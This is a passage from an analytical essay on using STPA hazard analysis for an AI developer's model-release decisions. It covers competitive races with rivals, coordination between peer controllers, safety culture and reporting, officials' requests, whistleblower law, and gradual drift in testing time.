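| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely here. So does adding teams, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, weak teams take most of the risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win.

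Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. When every team's capability is known to all, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes more risks when the second team is close behind.

In the race model, better information about a rival's progress can make the release committee take more risk. This conflicts with STPA's usual remedy, which is to give the committee better information when it is guessing. However, if the committee could confirm that the rival was also completing its tests, it would have less reason to cut its own short. The model cannot show this benefit, because at equilibrium every team already predicts the others' precautions correctly. An analyst who recommends better feedback about a rival should therefore specify whether it concerns the rival's progress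 or its safety work.

The percentages are not estimates for real AI companies. The model has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release many models and several sell theirs at once, so coming second is a much smaller loss. The model also leaves out customers and courts that could punish carelessness. An enmity of 1 is extreme too, since few people would be indifferent between a rival's success and a catastrophe. But the mechanism requires only a benefit from being first and a way to become first by taking fewer precautions. The AI company has both if customers tend to stay with whichever model they adopt first.

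### What an analysis of one company leaves out

Suppose the example company carries out a thorough STPA, writes all the right constraints and obeys them. In the two-team race, this means moving from a safety level of 0.5 to 1 while the rival stays at 0.5. The company's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, and its expected payoff halves. The chance of disaster falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent, because the careless rival now wins seven times out of eight.

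The company's analysis correctly shows that the company's own releases no longer lead to the hazard. But the people L-1 is supposed to protect are almost as likely to be harmed as before, now by a rival's model. The rival is outside the boundary that the analyst drew in the first step.

A government analyst could draw the boundary around both companies. The hazard would then cover any developer's model, and each company's early release would be an unsafe control action. STPA allows this wider boundary but does not require a company to use it. An analyst at the company can at least add a loss scenario in which the committee approves in week six because it expects the rival to release first. This scenario would explain the company's decision but would not show how its own plans had affected the rival's.

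Two companies can also create a hazard when neither has done anything unsafe by itself. Suppose the regulator has only enough staff to investigate incidents involving one new model at a time. Both companies finish their tests and release in the same week, and each model has a dangerous capability that the tests missed, as even good tests sometimes do. The regulator could have managed either release alone, but with both, it leaves the reports about one model unread for a month.

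### Extensions for controllers at the same level

STAMP addresses relations between equals. *Engineering a Safer World* includes coordination and communication among controllers in its general classification of accident causes. Two later doctoral theses at MIT, both supervised by Leveson, develop this into more detailed procedures.

Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, added steps to STPA for analyzing decision-makers who depend on one another. In this extension, STPA-Coordination, the analyst checks four ways coordination can be flawed and nine elements it needs. Johnson tried it on a plan to fly unmanned aircraft alongside military and civil ones, and reported that it gave insights the official hazard analysis lacked. He also applied a version for analyzing past accidents to a 2003 case in which a Patriot missile system fired on friendly forces.

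*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents STPA-Teaming, a method in which the analyst examines combinations of control actions and looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In a case study of crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones, using the method revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

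*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, an earlier presentation by Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), gives the basic procedure. It considers two controllers that share a process, each of which can provide or not provide each of two control actions. The analyst asks in what context each of the 16 resulting combinations would be unsafe. A further table covers timing, such as one controller starting before the other has stopped. The number of combinations grows quickly, so Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi developed an algorithm to manage them.

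Applied to the two AI companies, with one control action each, the first table has only four rows.

| Company | Rival | When the combination is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Does not release | Does not release | Both companies' older models have an unresolved dangerous capability that the new ones would remove [H-1] |
| Releases | Does not release | The company has not finished testing [H-1] |
| Does not release | Releases | The rival has not finished testing [H-1] |
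| Releases | Releases | The regulator can investigate only one new model at a time, and both have problems that testing missed [H-1] |

The last row records the overloaded regulator, which an analysis of either company alone could easily miss. Staggering the launches or giving the regulator more staff might fix the problem.

Much of Kopeikin and colleagues' vocabulary for interactions between controllers also applies to rivals. They classify interactions partly by whether the controllers are peers, whether they exchange messages or only observe each other, and whether they were designed together or "meet in field". They also classify intent as cooperative, adversarial or mixed. Two AI developers are peers with mixed intent that mostly observe each other and were not designed to work together.

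But the procedures are for teams. Kopeikin and colleagues applied their categories to 101 interactions described in aerospace publications, such as those between the collision-avoidance systems of two aircraft, which must coordinate their manoeuvres. Neither aircraft gains anything from a collision. If they collide, the cause is a problem with a message, an assumption or the division of authority, which the engineer can correct.

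*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to a Norwegian course for drone operators, who worked in alternating roles with up to three drones. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, which delayed their work. Stensrud and colleagues recommended a clearer interface and more training.

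Rivals can race even when they understand each other perfectly. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, the chance of a disaster was 67 percent when each team knew both teams' capabilities. Clearer messages would not have changed the result, because each team preferred its choice given what the other was doing. An analyst using these extensions would find the unsafe combinations but might then recommend better communication, which would not resolve the conflict of interest.

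Analysts would also benefit from asking, for each combination, whether either controller could gain by abandoning the safe combination on its own. AI companies often could, unlike the collision-avoidance systems, and in those cases a remedy has to change what the companies gain or give somebody authority over both. This question comes from game theory, and neither the *Handbook* nor the combination tables require it.

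AI researchers who use STPA have recognized a similar gap. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) developed prompts for finding how people might lose control of an AI system. They list systems "where no single controller exists" among those their work does not yet fully address.

### A safety rule that refers to rivals

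Competition can also enter the model through a company's own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards they require. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

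Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism when the new version came out. A reasonable argument for it is that strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless rival's model, and they may send customers to that rival. The careful company in the two-team race was in this position, since it gave up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by about six percentage points.

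For an STPA analyst, the provision makes competition much easier to handle. "Lower the safeguard requirements" is a control action by OpenAI's leadership, and the rival's conduct is part of its context. Two of the entries in the four-way search might be:

- Provided: OpenAI lowers its requirements when the rival's system is less dangerous than its own.
- Wrong duration: OpenAI keeps the lower requirements after the rival has added safeguards or withdrawn its system.

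The duty to confirm that the risks have changed should help prevent the first. None of the four conditions concerns restoring the old requirements, so the second has no matching constraint. An analyst could find this specific omission without any theory of competition.

Examining one company at a time is less effective for understanding what happens if several companies adopt the same rule. Suppose that three developers with the rule have safeguards at level 8 on some scale, and a fourth, without it, releases a high-risk system with safeguards at level 2. Each of the three could move down to level 3 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each might correctly judge that its own change adds little to the overall risk, but the three changes together could add a great deal. The fourth developer would then have led the others to lower their safeguards, despite having no authority over them.

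OpenAI could prevent this by accounting for other companies' likely responses when it assesses the overall risk. An analyst could write that as a constraint, but only if they were thinking about the other companies.

The provision may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. This followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and signs that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model was close to a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level. The document still linked to the April 2025 version as the company's framework.

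### Proposals for a shared controller

OpenAI's response to Astra shows what a company can do alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also from August 2026, described how stronger monitoring and security would guide the pace of the company's own work. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent, which OpenAI bears whether or not its rivals do the same.

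In November, OpenAI called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026). OpenAI argued that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and reported that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage.

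In a control structure, a proposal like this could add a controller above the two rival companies, which they currently lack. The race model shows why the companies might want one. If an authority required both teams in the earlier example to keep their safety at 0.9 or higher, both would choose exactly 0.9. The chance of a disaster would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. Neither team could achieve this by itself. A company could therefore support such a rule out of self-interest, but its support would not show that the rule is bad.

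The controller's main control action could be "permit development past the threshold", and its feedback would include evidence about each company's safeguards. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. It has not specified where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check. If each developer judged its own results, the system would have no new controller, and the companies would have similar rules and the same reasons to interpret them generously.

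The four-way search is useful here, as it is for any controller. Granting permission is unsafe when the safeguards are inadequate, but withholding it could also be unsafe if the authority stops a careful developer while a careless one in another country approaches the same threshold. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when only one company is careful.

Opponents of such proposals say they lead to regulatory capture, in which an authority serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers could help write tests that they can easily afford but small competitors cannot. Finance offers some grounds for this concern. Spencer found that the agencies rating banks and their securities were paid by the institutions they rated, that banks had growing political power, and that regulators earned far less than the people they regulated.

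The race model cannot settle this dispute because it does not account for the harm of a few companies holding a great deal of power. In the model, fewer teams usually means less risk, so a rule that drove out small developers would look like an improvement. However, OpenAI wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

STPA can represent both concerns if the stakeholders agree to list concentrated power as a loss. The analyst would add a matching hazard, such as a small group of developers controlling access to the most capable models. "The authority sets a test that only the largest developers can afford" would then be an unsafe control action. The constraint might require the authority to pay for the tests or charge each developer according to its revenue. STPA leaves the stakeholders to decide whether to list this loss, and they would probably include the large developers.

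## Culture, norms and informal communication

The example company's habit of not raising doubts once a release date is set is part of its culture. Unlike an authority over AI developers, the habit has no name, set of powers or start date. Safety researchers often start from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein's account of culture, which is summarized in *Safety Culture*, a chapter from the National Academies Press. Schein distinguished artifacts, such as how people dress, from the beliefs and values that members profess, and both from basic assumptions, which members take for granted without noticing. A group learns its assumptions by solving problems together.

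*Engineering a Safer World* reports that, before the Columbia accident, managers in NASA's human spaceflight programme received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline. In Schein's terms, the screen saver was an artifact, while a statement that safety comes first would be a professed value. The underlying assumption was that NASA could do anything with enough effort, and such an assumption can affect a decision without anybody mentioning it.

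### Why the four questions do not fit

Suppose that people at the example company assume a release date is settled once the company has announced it. The analyst cannot apply STPA's search for unsafe control actions to this assumption, because nobody sends it. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, describe organizational culture as something that all members create and no group owns. The assumption formed gradually over several releases, so it cannot have come too early or too late. The company also cannot withhold it for a week, and if the staff stopped holding it, another assumption about dates would take its place.

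An analyst could still draw a box labelled "culture" above everyone, but, as with a box for the market, nobody could carry out the resulting constraints.

Identifiable people control some of what shapes a culture. The chief executive decides whom to promote, and the release committee decides how to answer bad news. Reason (1997), in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, argued that national cultures come largely from shared values, while organizational cultures are shaped mainly by shared practices. If so, an analyst can analyze much of an organization's culture by examining practices that somebody controls. Glendon and Stanton are more doubtful. On the interpretive view they describe, managers who try to manipulate a culture quickly will probably fail because they misunderstand how it changes. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington,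 2026), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives this doubt some support. It reports that many attempts to improve safety culture fail because they lack evidence-based strategies.

### One assumption in many decisions

An analyst can represent culture as a bias in several control algorithms at once. The assumption about release dates could affect four of the example company's control actions.

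| Control action | Decision rule under the assumption | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Board sets yearly goals | Ask whether launches are on schedule, seldom what testing found | Sets a launch goal that leaves less than ten weeks for testing [H-1] |
| Chief executive appoints committee members | Prefer people who have delivered on time | Appoints nobody who understands the tests when a model may be dangerous [H-1] |
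| Release committee commissions an evaluation | Order the tests that fit before the date | Commissions six weeks of tests when the model needs ten [H-1] |
| Release committee approves release | Approve unless somebody objects | Approves in week six [H-1] |

STPA allows each of these entries. But an analyst who examines the control actions one at a time may attribute each entry to its own local cause, such as an ambitious board or a badly chosen committee, and recommend four separate remedies. The analyst would then miss that a single assumption can defeat several safeguards at once.

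Adding another reviewer, the usual remedy, does much less against a shared assumption than against individual oversights. Suppose three people could each object to a release, and each speaks up about a given doubt 70 percent of the time. If they decide independently, all three stay silent in 2.7 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and a fourth reviewer would cut this to under 1 percent. Now suppose that in 30 percent of releases they all assume the date is settled and say nothing, while in the rest they all speak up. Each person still speaks up 70 percent of the time, but all three stay silent in 30 percent of cases, and a fourth reviewer who shares the assumption would not change that. The numbers are invented, and real people fall somewhere between the two cases.

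An analyst can look for such assumptions by working backward from the completed loss scenarios. The analyst would collect the decision rules in them, look for a belief that several rules share, and then ask which other control actions that belief could affect. The *Handbook* does not require this step.

### A filter on feedback

Culture also affects which information people pass on, sometimes without anybody deciding to hold it back. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a review of research on safety and culture, describes the sociologist Thomas Beamish's study of an oil field in California's Guadalupe Dunes, where oil leaked for 38 years. The agencies responsible had procedures for sudden, dramatic spills but no category for slow ones, so the leak counted as routine. When oil began to appear in the ocean, experts treated it as an emergency, the nearest category they had, and responded in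 ways that did not suit decades of seepage.

In other cases somebody does decide. Suppose that in week four, one of the example company's evaluators sees the new model get further into a practice network than its other scores suggest, but she can't reproduce the result. She reported a similar result during the previous release, and the committee postponed the launch by three days. The cause turned out to be a faulty test, and a committee member asked in front of her colleagues whether the team checked its work. Nobody punished her, but this time she keeps the odd result in her own notes and reports only the completed tests, which found nothing.

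The control structure has an arrow for test results from the evaluation team to the committee. The team sends reports through this channel every week, but they don't include her doubt. Under the committee's working rule, her silence counts as good news. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, warns that people do not notice when a signal fails to arrive and don't update their beliefs in response.

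STPA requires the analyst to explain the missing feedback. An analyst who writes only "the evaluator does not report the result" will probably recommend a rule that evaluators must report everything. Leveson observes in *Engineering a Safer World* that accident investigators often make this kind of recommendation and that people soon return to their old behaviour. She gives three reasons people do not use reporting systems: the system is awkward, earlier reports seemed to vanish into a "black hole", or they fear that a report will be used against them or make more work. The last reason applies to the evaluator, though she fears embarrassment more than discipline.

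The analyst can go further by adding the committee's reaction to the diagram as a control action, "respond to a reported doubt", and putting it through the usual search:

- Not provided: the committee does not tell the evaluator what became of her doubt, when the model has a dangerous capability.
- Provided: the committee demands proof before it will investigate, when the doubt concerns a real capability.
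- Wrong time or order: the committee responds only after it has approved release.
- Wrong duration: the committee stops investigating at the first harmless explanation, before anyone has confirmed it.

A bad response to a report, like a withheld bonus, does much of its damage at the next release, so the analyst has to look beyond the current one. The constraints follow Leveson's advice to acknowledge each report, thank the person who made it, and later tell them what happened. Treating the response as a control action is the most useful thing STPA can do with a culture of silence, because the analyst can then examine what a named group does instead of just noting that "people are afraid to speak". This does not cover everything the evaluator learns from, such as her colleagues' jokes and who gets promoted.

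Organizations can make reporting easier and safer, but protecting people who report may affect what they report. One large air traffic control project replaced awkward forms by asking engineers only to copy the safety staff on their ordinary emails about problems. American pilots who report to a national database get limited protection from punishment. In a NASA study of nine years of helicopter incidents, violations of regulations were by far the largest category of reports, perhaps because the people who filed them wanted the protection. Leveson says the database is still very useful, but an analyst should not assume that the number of reports of each kind shows how often each kind of problem occurs.

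A report also does not help if nobody uses it. The type of valve that stuck open in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had already stuck open 11 times at other plants in nine years. The regulator collected reports of such failures but did not analyse them consistently.

### Stringfellow's guidewords

So far, the example company's analyst has had to think of culture without help from the procedure. Stringfellow's four-stage method, SHOW, extends STPA to provide that help.

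In the first, the analyst identifies goals, losses, hazards and safety constraints, much as in ordinary STPA.

In the second, the analyst draws the control structure with more parties in it. Besides those with authority, Stringfellow includes anyone an accident would affect and anyone, such as a lobbyist or a union, who can influence the people responsible for requirements. The example company's investors would qualify even without a contract, and the rival arguably would too.

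In the third, the analyst lists each controller's safety controls and the ways it could violate them, by comparing its responsibilities with what it might do.

The main innovation is in the fourth stage, where the analyst uses nine guidewords to find what could distort each controller's goals, control algorithm, process model, understanding of the organization, and coordination with others.

| Guideword | What the analyst considers |
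|---|---|
| History | Experience, education, cultural norms, patterns of behaviour |
| Pressures | Time, schedule, resources, production, incentives, pay, politics |
| Resources | Staff, money, time |
| Safety culture | Values, expectations, incident reporting, work-arounds |
| Communication | Language, procedures, data, information people need |
| Tools and interface | Risk assessments, checklists, displays |
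| Training | Formal, informal and on-the-job training |
| Human cognition | Risk tolerance, suitability of the task for people |
| Human physiology | Lack of sleep, intoxication |

For "Pressures", for instance, the analyst identifies the pressures on a controller and how they can change over time, then asks whether they could make the controller prioritize its goals unsafely. If so, the organization's design needs to change. The analyst then repeats this for the whole organization, including its budgets, communication channels and contracts with outsiders.

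Stringfellow derived the guidewords from accident reports in aviation, energy, manufacturing and medicine, grouping the circumstances that explained each bad decision until no new groups appeared. She then tested them on further accidents and needed no additions. This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost anything fits under a heading as broad as "History". Competition is not on the list, though an analyst could file it under "Pressures".

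In one of her worked examples, surgeons in a hospital's outpatient unit are supposed to screen patients for risk before certain procedures, using factors such as age and blood pressure. If the screen shows a high risk, the surgeon must wait for an anaesthesiologist. The analysis starts from two unsafe actions, skipping the screen and ignoring its result.

"Tools" and the surgeon's process model show that surgeons consider the screen inaccurate and a waste of time. Stringfellow judged that they were right about its quality, so an analyst looking only for false beliefs would have missed this one. "Resources" covers the wait for an anaesthesiologist, which can be long. "Pressures" covers the schedule. Nobody has ordered surgeons to hurry, but a nurse manager ranks them every week by how fully they use their time, and those with high rankings get better operating slots and the nurses they prefer.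 Surgeons also rarely see the consequences, because somebody else often treats the complications.

Examining coordination and the organization reveals barriers to speaking up. A nurse can object when a surgeon works too fast, but a deferential nurse paired with a forceful surgeon may not. Surgeons could complain to a quality committee, but its members' pay depends on productivity. People use anonymous reporting only for minor matters. The remedies include a better screen that surgeons cannot waive, more power for nurses to report rushing, and pay that rewards surgeons for fewer complications, adjusted for their patients' risk.

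This method requires the analyst to consider pressures, safety culture and communication, which was previously optional, because these guidewords are part of its fourth stage. The analyst would also consider the silent evaluator at this stage, since Stringfellow tells the analyst to check whether a controller values the channel that carries reports from low-ranked staff, and suggests asking people whether they fear repercussions for disclosing safety information.

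The analyst is required only to ask the question, and still has to work out how each guideword applies and decide when to stop. Stringfellow concedes that this flexibility lets analysts stop where it is convenient, and that she cannot prove the method complete. The method also takes longer. The example company's control structure has four controllers, so applying nine guidewords to five aspects of each gives up to 180 combinations, before the analyst has examined the organization as a whole. The surgical example draws on her own study of data from a Boston hospital, so it shows how to organize what an analyst already knows about pressure better than it shows how to discover it. An analyst who follows only the *Handbook*'s four basic steps is still allowed, but not required, to consider these influences.

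### Requests from officials

People with a great deal of formal power can also communicate informally. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

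The order to Anthropic is a control action. The request to OpenAI is harder to classify, because a control action requires authority and a company may refuse a request. But a government that asks for a limited release may be able to compel one. A sensible test is whether whoever made the request could respond to a refusal by ordering the same thing or something more burdensome. If so, the analyst should draw the request as a control action and note that its authority is implied. The same request from a senator with no power over exports would belong among the other inputs, alongside an investor's hope for a launch soon.

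Unlike a culture, a request has a sender, a moment and an end, so the four-way search works on it even if people dispute the authority behind it. For the example company, the entries might include:

- Provided: the official asks the company to hold back a corrected model while the older one in use has an unresolved dangerous capability [H-1].
- Wrong duration: the official lifts the request before anyone has resolved the capability that prompted it [H-1].

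The analyst should also consider how the company learns what the official wants. An order normally states its terms, but a telephone request may leave the company guessing what would satisfy the government, and other developers may hear only a rumour of it. The company can remedy this by asking for the request in writing, with the reason for it and the condition that would end it.

Officials can also press for decisions that increase risk. In another of Stringfellow's examples, the FAA let the US border agency fly a surveillance drone that later crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The FAA waived its airworthiness requirement and let the agency certify the drone itself. Under "Pressures", Stringfellow recorded great political pressure to approve the flights quickly for national security reasons. The FAA had no regulatory authority over the border agency, only the power to approve or refuse its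 flights. A diagram with an arrow for that approval would not show the political pressure behind it.

### Speaking up at AI companies

Some of the best-documented evidence about silence at AI companies concerns contracts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company released former employees from the obligation. The same month Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

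This kind of agreement is easy to put into an STPA model because the company issues it. "OpenAI makes vested shares conditional on silence" is a control action that can cut off feedback to regulators and the public. Leike's remark is more like the findings about culture in accident reports. He was in a position to know, but he was also in dispute with the company, and his remark doesn't identify a decision that would have gone differently.

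Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they were concerned about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements against criticism, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic gave staff a way to report breaches anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

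California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has made part of this a legal requirement. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These rules address two of the three reasons Leveson gives for people not reporting, since the updates keep reports from disappearing without a response and the ban on retaliation reduces fear.

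The statute protects employees with strong evidence better than those with only a doubt. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would include the example company's evaluator but perhaps not a product engineer who notices something odd. A single result that the evaluator can't reproduce falls far short of showing a specific and substantial danger, and her employer would not break the law by making her feel foolish. Testing is supposed to produce early, uncertain doubts, and for these, how the committee treats the person raising them probably matters more than the statute.

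The contracts and the law show what could silence or protect people, but not how often evaluators at real companies have kept doubts to themselves, and such silence leaves few documents.

### Culture as a lever

Many sociologists would object to how this analysis treats culture. Silbey counted more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, up from 570 in the previous decade. Much of this work treats culture as a set of attitudes that managers can measure and improve, or as a feature of organizational design that makes people reliable. Silbey argues instead that culture emerges from what people do and say to one another, and that nobody can use it as a tool to prevent accidents. Following the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, she describes culture as the context in which events make sense rather than a power that causes them.

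*How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) traces the distinction between functionalist and interpretive views of safety culture to a debate that ran from the late 1980s to the mid-2000s. Stringfellow takes the functionalist view. She defines a safety culture as something an organization has, which people can influence and "even engineer" by changing the organization's procedures.

Silbey also found hardly any reference to power, conflict or inequality in the literature that promotes safety culture. Junior staff often have critical information, she writes, but cannot persuade their superiors that it is credible or relevant. Stian Antonsen made a related complaint the same year in "Safety Culture and the Issue of Power". *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research*, a later chapter, also draws attention to what happens when groups with different expertise and language meet.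 At the example company, the arrow could carry the evaluator's doubt to the committee without changing the committee's process model, because the members trust their own judgment over a junior colleague's.

Silbey criticizes Leveson by name for a 2006 proposal, made with colleagues, to continually compare an organization's behaviour with its design and correct the differences. Silbey objects that people remake an organization every time they act, so each new safety procedure creates a somewhat different organization from the one the engineers modelled. She also thinks the engineers are too confident that they can collect the information they need and trust it.

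Leveson and Silbey agree on some points. In a passage quoted in *How do Safety Management Systems Work?*, a thread on a maritime forum, Leveson warns that superficial fixes are unlikely to last if they leave an organization's shared values and norms unchanged. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes research on "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers, for confusing reliability with safety. Silbey criticizes the same research for treating culture as uniform and easy to shape. Silbey's complaint that talk of safety culture shifts responsibility onto the lowest-ranked workers also applies poorly to Leveson's work. *Engineering a Safer World* criticizes investigators for looking no further than operators because this spares management, and it calls for audits of the upper levels of an organization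 as well as the lower ones.

Leveson and Silbey differ most over whether people's interests conflict. Leveson calls it a myth that safety conflicts with an organization's other goals, because safety pays in the long run. In one of her examples, a manufacturer changed how its workers loaded power presses to make the work safer. It expected to lose output, but production rose by 5 to 15 percent. Silbey's reply to this general view is that even when everybody gains from safety, they do not gain equally. Both claims can be true of the same company. Ten weeks of testing may well be good for the example company over ten years, but that is a weak argument to people who will not be there that long. The company's investors will decide in two months, and an executive who sells shares after the launch may be gone before any harm appears.

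*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of accident investigations in the Norwegian oil industry, found that citing culture as the explanation may end the search for causes too early. "Poor safety culture" in a loss scenario has the same defect as "time pressure". For every feedback arrow, the analyst could instead ask who would be worse off if the message were true, and whether that person can ignore the sender without repercussions.

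Silbey also thinks competing centres of power, such as unions, regulators and courts, can make dangerous technologies safer. STPA can represent this idea well because it concerns authority. The example company could let the evaluation team block a release until the committee has answered its doubts in writing, without first changing anyone's values. The team would still have to use that power against colleagues who consider the release date settled, as Stringfellow's nurses would have to use theirs against a surgeon in a hurry.

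## How pressure builds up over time

An evaluation team with the power to block a release can still lose most of its testing time. If each evaluation is only slightly shorter than the last, the team has little to object to in any single release. Safety researchers call this gradual movement toward higher risk "drift".

### Rasmussen's boundaries

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents one of the most influential models of drift. Rules never specify a job completely, so people have some freedom in how they do it. Rasmussen drew this freedom as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives the staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third may cause an accident.

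Inside this space, people keep varying how they work in small ways, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers press for lower costs, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Together these pressures push work toward the boundary of safe operation, even if nobody intends it.

Safety campaigns counter this pressure, but Rasmussen expected them to work only while someone keeps them up. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people adapt and use up the extra room. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible to the people who work near it and let them learn to cope there.

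Extra layers of protection make the boundary harder to see. When a system has several safeguards, weakening one has no immediate effect, and how much one person can safely cut depends on what others have already cut. Before a ferry capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each tried to save money in their own area, and none of them could easily see the combined result. At the example company, evaluators might shorten a test because the released model has filters against misuse, while engineers might loosen a filter because the model passed its evaluation.

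Rasmussen's model explains why work moves toward the boundary. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why the people involved may still believe they are safe. In what she calls the normalization of deviance, experts repeatedly reinterpret a departure from expected performance as acceptable. Before both shuttle accidents, NASA's engineers saw warning signs that were mixed (damage on one flight, less on the next), weak (too unusual to seem likely to recur) or routine (so frequent that they looked like normal operation). Each safe landing strengthened the belief that the problem was harmless. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so they confirmed the engineers' conclusions. NASA's staff were convinced they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules.

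### Twelve releases without an incident

Suppose the example company's evaluations take ten weeks at first and get half a week shorter after each release without an incident. The evaluators trim tests that have never found anything, and the release committee schedules each evaluation based on how long the last one took. After twelve such releases, an evaluation takes four weeks.

To see why the company might not notice, suppose also that one new model in ten has a dangerous capability that will cause an incident unless the tests find it. Ten weeks of testing always find it, and the chance falls in proportion to the time spent, so five weeks find it half the time. These numbers are invented.

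| Release | Weeks of testing | Change from last release | Change from first release | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – | 0% |
| 2 | 9.5 | −5% | −5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 8 | −6% | −20% | 2% |
| 9 | 6 | −8% | −40% | 4% |
| 13 | 4 | −11% | −60% | 6% |

Each evaluation looks much like the one before it. The company also has about a 71 percent chance of getting through the first twelve releases without an incident, so a clean record is only weak evidence that its testing is still adequate. But the committee is likely to treat that record as a sign that the tests it dropped were unnecessary.

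The control structure for the thirteenth release has the same controllers and arrows as the one for the first. None of its control actions is an instruction to shorten evaluation. A constraint that the committee must not approve a release before the evaluation is complete doesn't help, because the team has completed the four weeks it planned. A constraint requiring ten weeks of evaluation would catch the change at the second release, but only if somebody still checks it and the company doesn't grant an exception for half a week.

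The diagram includes "Commission an evaluation", so an analyst could write that the committee commissions four weeks of testing when the model needs ten. But an analyst working at the time of the first release sees a company that tests for ten weeks, and one who arrives at the thirteenth may take four weeks as normal. Neither sees the trend unless they ask how the practice has changed or could change. *Engineering a Safer World* covers the degradation of controls over time in its chapter on STPA. The *Handbook*'s basic procedure allows for such drift but leaves it to the analyst to foresee how a control might weaken and write a scenario about it.

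Rasmussen's field studies raise a more basic problem for any method that examines decisions one by one. He found that decisions in familiar work are very hard to isolate, because people mostly choose among known options out of habit. The thirteenth evaluation might last four weeks because somebody copied the previous schedule, without the committee discussing its length.

### Adding time to the control structure

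Leveson wrote in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) that a series of decisions and adaptations can bring a system to a high-risk state "without any particular decision to do so". She proposed combining the control structure with a system dynamics model, and tried this on the public water system of Ontario, Canada.

System dynamics is a method for simulating how quantities change over time. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like the water in a bath, and flows raise or lower it, like the tap and the drain. Stocks and flows can form feedback loops, which either amplify a change (reinforcing loops) or counteract it (balancing loops).

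In the example, the length of an evaluation is a stock, and each quiet release drains half a week from it. Now add a reinforcing loop. Shorter evaluations let the company launch sooner, investors come to expect this, and the next cut is larger. If each cut exceeds the previous one by a fraction r, the number of weeks left after n quiet releases is

10 − 0.5 × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) / r

When r is zero, every cut is half a week and the result is simply 10 − 0.5n.

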